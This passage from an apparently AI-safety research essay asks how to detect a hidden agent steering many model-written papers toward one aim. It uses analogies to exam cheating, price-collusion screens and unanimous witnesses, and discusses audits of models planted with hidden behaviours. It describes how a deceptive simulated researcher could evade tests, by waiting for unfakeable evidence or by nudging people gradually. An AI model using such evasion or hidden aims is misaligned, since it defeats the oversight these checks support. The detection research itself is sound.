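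Accused students most often say that their answers match because they studied together. Wesolowsky replies that many students study together but sit apart, so if studying together were enough, the program should have flagged many such pairs. In more than 40 classes, it flagged only one pair who had not sat next to each other, about as many as chance would produce.

The same defence is much stronger for generated papers, because all hundred came from the same weights. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about double what chance would produce. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models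 that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If mistakes coincided that often in the earlier exam example, students working alone would make the same mistake on about 3.5% of questions instead of 1%. A shared mistake would then be only about 6 times as likely with copying as without it, instead of 20 times. The ratio could be even lower for two papers from one model.

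Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to allow for tempting mistakes. They sampled five answers to each question from each of 38 models, and set aside the pairs of answers in which both were right. Among the rest, they counted how often both answers made the same mistake. They then estimated how often this should happen by chance, using how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models:

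$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

A score of 0 means that two models share no more mistakes than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The average score was about 0.14 both for models whose answers to open-ended questions were closest in meaning and for those whose answers were furthest apart. Similarity between two models' texts is therefore a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes, so it makes sense to score text similarity and shared mistakes separately in research papers too.

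Papers contain many mistakes that can be scored, such as misread figures, faulty arithmetic and citations to nonexistent work. Like other repeated details, a shared mistake is more suspicious if ordinary models rarely make it and if it serves an agent's aim, in this case making AI summaries look better than they are.

The random seating in Levitt and Lin's study suggests a more direct test, because it changed the students' opportunity to copy without changing what they had learned. For generated papers, the user could say in half the prompts that the company will read only this paper, and in the other half that it will combine a hundred papers written separately from the same request. If an agent were dividing a plan among its papers, the division should be clearer in the papers from the second set of prompts. Shared training alone would not explain this difference, but an honest author might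 also write a narrower paper as a contribution to a larger collection. The user would therefore have to check whether the differences between the papers added up to something harmful.

### Prices that move too little

Secret price agreements between companies can also show up as unusually stable prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied suppliers that had rigged bids to sell frozen fish to the US military. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price of frozen perch fell by 16%, but its standard deviation rose by 263%. The suppliers' costs became only 52% more variable, too little to explain the increase in price variation.

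Prices also began to follow costs more closely. In generated papers, independent authors should change their recommendation when the evidence changes, just as competing suppliers raise their prices when fish costs more. A recommendation that stays the same regardless of the evidence is more suspicious than one that is merely popular. The shuffled-data control described earlier is one way to test for this.

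Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for similar conspiracies among petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky. They searched for groups of neighbouring stations with prices that were both unusually steady and unusually high, since collusion should benefit the sellers. They found none between 1996 and 2002. Relative to their average, prices at the most variable station varied only about one and a half times as much as those at the steadiest, compared with a more than fourfold change in the perch case. They also noted that prices can be steady without collusion, because oil companies set them centrally at some stations.

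Searching for sameness without a second condition, such as high prices, can waste a lot of effort. In the 1970s, a US Department of Justice unit investigated identical bids for government contracts and found no conspiracies in six years. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues doubted whether screening was a good use of investigators' time and admitted that the Louisville result might mean only that their screen had missed something. But screening can work. In 2016, the Swiss competition authority punished a group of construction firms that a more detailed statistical screen had picked out.

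The second condition for a set of papers would be that the shared recommendation benefits the suspected agent. The recommendation of AI-written summaries in the opening example meets this condition, so it deserves a closer look than an equally popular recommendation to back up the logs. Meeting the condition is weak evidence on its own, since honest authors often recommend things that would also benefit an AI.

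### Witnesses who all agree

Besides possibly revealing a common author, agreement affects whether a reader should believe the recommendation. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can eventually make a claim less credible.

Their main example is a police line-up. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, then after *n* witnesses have all picked the suspect:

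$$P(\text{guilty})=\frac{0.99\times 0.52^n+0.01\times 0.9^n}{0.99\,(0.52^n+0.13^n)+0.02\times 0.9^n}$$

The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses agree, then falls to about 59% when ten do. Even in a reliable line-up, ten honest witnesses would rarely all identify the culprit, so their unanimity suggests that the line-up is biased. It raises the probability of bias from 1% to about 83%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses.

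Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish court of 23 judges, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

The result depends on honest witnesses being unreliable. If they recognised a guilty suspect 99% of the time, thirteen of them would all do so in 88% of cases, and unanimity would be no surprise. Likewise, it is reassuring when a hundred papers agree on a simple calculation, but if they agree on a question that divides human experts, they probably have something in common besides the truth. A biased prompt, a popular opinion or a hidden agent could each have the same effect as the biased line-up, and we can't tell from the witness calculation which is responsible.

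A shared source doesn't necessarily make the claim doubtful, though. Another example in the same paper is a clay pot that may come from Britain or Italy, and a test that goes wrong for pots made by an unusual process. If 80% of such pots are British, enough positive results leave an 80% chance that this one is British. Similarly, if widely repeated opinions in the training text are right 80% of the time, a user who discovers that the papers all repeat one such opinion should still think it is probably right. The figure could be far lower if the source is an agent that wants to mislead the user.

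The model also assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, and it simplifies by treating each line-up as either completely fair or badly biased for every witness. Gunn and colleagues say that smaller biases would require a different calculation, and that the results would depend heavily on how common each degree of bias was.

Strange details seem to help avoid some of these problems. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Each might be lying, but if a liar would invent that story one time in a thousand, two independent liars would both invent it only one time in a million. Judging the two statements together therefore gives them more weight than judging each alone.

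If two papers come from one model, a one-in-a-thousand estimate of the chance that they share an odd detail could be far too low, since ordinary models also repeat odd details. If the model invents the same detail in 90% of its papers, two papers written independently will share it 81% of the time. The user therefore has to measure how often the detail appears in ordinary samples before giving it extra weight as evidence of coordination.

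### Changing one thing at a time

A practical test could combine these methods. Before sampling any papers, the user lists choices that the prompt and the evidence leave open, such as which AI system writes the summaries and whether reviewers can still see the full logs. A few human experts can judge which choices are open, and existing human papers show how much people differ on them. The user also lists checkable facts, to score shared mistakes separately.

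The user then draws several sets of papers, changing one thing each time:

| What changes | If the agreement disappears | If the agreement remains |
|---|---|---|
| The named author | It may have come from that author's known views | The evidence, training or an agent could explain it |
| The wording | A phrase may have triggered it, or other authors may now be writing | It doesn't depend on one phrase |
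| The evidence | The authors were probably responding to it | A habit, a strong belief or an aim may be responsible |
| The subject | It was specific to the first subject | The model's output may be narrow in general |
| The model | Something particular to the first model may be responsible | The claim may be true, or the models may share training text |

A neutral prompt should be as close as possible to the original without giving any agent a reason to care about the answer. For the opening example, the user might ask how a library should summarise its borrowing records. If nearly all of the resulting papers also recommend AI summaries, the model probably tends to recommend them whatever the subject. Neutral subjects are especially useful if an agent might be writing everything the model produces, because papers on another AI subject could then serve the same aim and make the original papers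 look normal.

Sampling from a different model adds only limited independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shared training text, similar post-training and similar designs are possible reasons. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

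For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law study, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A user who trusted a recommendation because most models gave it could easily be trusting a shared mistake.

Models can also produce similar outputs when neither descends from the other. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that two medical models developed separately may look related because they learned from similar data or answer questions in the same narrow field. Extensive changes to a model can also hide a real relationship. Whether two models agree about AI supervision therefore doesn't establish whether the same agent is present in both.

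The most suspicious result would be a recommendation that human experts are divided on, that benefits an AI, and that this model, unlike others, keeps making when the author, wording and evidence change. That would rule out many innocent explanations, but not a habit from post-training, such as a general tendency to favor giving work to AI systems. Such a habit could produce the same recommendation without any agent having a goal. Comparing the model with its base model would help show whether the recommendation came from post-training, but post-training might also have created the agent.

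### Questioning a simulated researcher

Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, had earlier proposed changing the conditions around a simulated researcher to find out what kind of author it is. He imagined a model predicting the work of Alice, a researcher who seems good at alignment. She might be competent and honest, merely overconfident, or a deceptive AI.

To make an overconfident Alice less likely, the user adds that she has proved many difficult theorems, then asks her for some of the proofs and checks them. To expose a deceptive Alice, the user describes situations in which an AI with harmful aims would gain by revealing itself. For example, the leaders of a country losing a war might offer an AI control in return for help. An honest Alice should refuse. The user can then ask the model what people in that world observe, to see whether she has taken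 over.

Jermyn also suggested a form of repeated sampling in which the user asks for a textbook on alignment, written in a future where people have worked on the problem for many years. The user samples several versions from futures with different timescales, resources and restrictions. Comparing the versions and checking their proofs by computer should catch obvious failures.

He recognised that a deceptive Alice might refuse every obvious offer of power and instead influence people so gradually that they thought every decision was their own. She might also notice that the situation was too convenient to be real. One objection was that she could wait for evidence that is very hard to fake but easy to check, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. If the model can't produce them, she may behave well throughout the test and misbehave only in the real world.

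Unlikely conditions in a prompt can also increase the chance of getting the author the user wants to avoid. One commenter gave the example of a future in which people have banned simulations. A deceptive AI that has already taken over and staged the ban might be a more likely explanation than the society that distrusts computers the user may have in mind. Another commenter's objection implies that a prompt saying researchers have solved alignment also fits a world where they only think they have.

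The agreement check is also difficult because changing Alice's situation may change which Alice the model predicts. An Alice who refuses power in a war story may not be the author who recommended AI summaries to a company. Putting the questions at the end of a finished paper, as suggested earlier for the markers of agency, would help, but the new situation may then seem out of place.

A commenter on a related proposal asked whether most reasonable descriptions of an ideal alignment researcher would lead a model to give similar advice, or whether two similar prompts could lead to radically different advice. The answer depends on which prompts count as reasonable and on what advice the user is willing to accept. The proposal's author expected a very good predictor to give similar advice in response to similar prompts, and had found larger models less sensitive to phrasing, though only from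 limited experience with GPT-3. The gene-selection results described earlier show that two prompts with nearly the same meaning can produce different answers, each of them stable.

If a paper's advice changes when the prompt is reworded, that is a good reason to distrust the paper, whoever wrote it. Advice that stays the same is harder to interpret, because it could reflect the truth or an agent that is present under every wording. Rewording the prompt is therefore a better test of whether the advice depends on accidents of phrasing than of whether the author is human.

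### Testing the check on planted agents

To measure how often this check works, researchers need to try it on models where the answer is known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a possible starting point. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess.

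An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which gave the models many varied texts to continue. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. A check that works on one kind of planted agent may fail on another, so a trial needs several kinds.

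It also needs proof that the planting worked. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened thirteen of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. One that failed was supposed to subtly favour Russian interests in its policy analysis, which is probably the closest of the thirteen to a hidden author of research papers. A check could work perfectly and still find nothing in that model, because the model may not have learned the behaviour.

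AuditBench models play an AI assistant with a hidden behaviour, so testing the agreement check would require new models. Researchers could train a model to write as an agent with a definite aim whenever a user asks for a paper by a human expert on certain subjects. Other versions could do this in only half or a tenth of their papers, since an agent that appears rarely leaves a much weaker trace. Some agents should repeat one recommendation and others should spread a harmful plan over several papers, because a check that catches the repeated recommendation may miss the divided plan.

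Each planted agent needs a control that received the same amount of harmless training. Additional training can make a model's output less varied whatever it teaches, so comparing the agent with an untouched model would exaggerate the check's success. Other controls should imitate the innocent explanations for agreement. One might be trained on many documents claiming that AI summaries catch more problems, without acquiring any aim. If the check flags this control as often as the agent, it detects strong opinions rather than hidden aims. Giving both models good evidence against summaries might separate them, because the control should then favor summaries less, while the agent should switch to another argument for them.

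The people running the check shouldn't know which models contain agents, and should fix their measures and thresholds in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their models, and a trial of the agreement check could likewise use some models for practice and others for the final test. It would be useful to compare the check with Kane and colleagues' method, which trains only a small part of a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already hides the behaviour learns it more readily than one that doesn't.

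The trial would have to be large. Even if the check flagged none of 56 control models, its true false alarm rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, if the check caught 80% of agents and the user had started with a 1% suspicion, a flagged set of papers would have only about a 13% chance of coming from an agent. Researchers would also need to train some agents to avoid the check, just as Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs not to confess, because a check that catches naive agents could still miss one that varies its papers on purpose.
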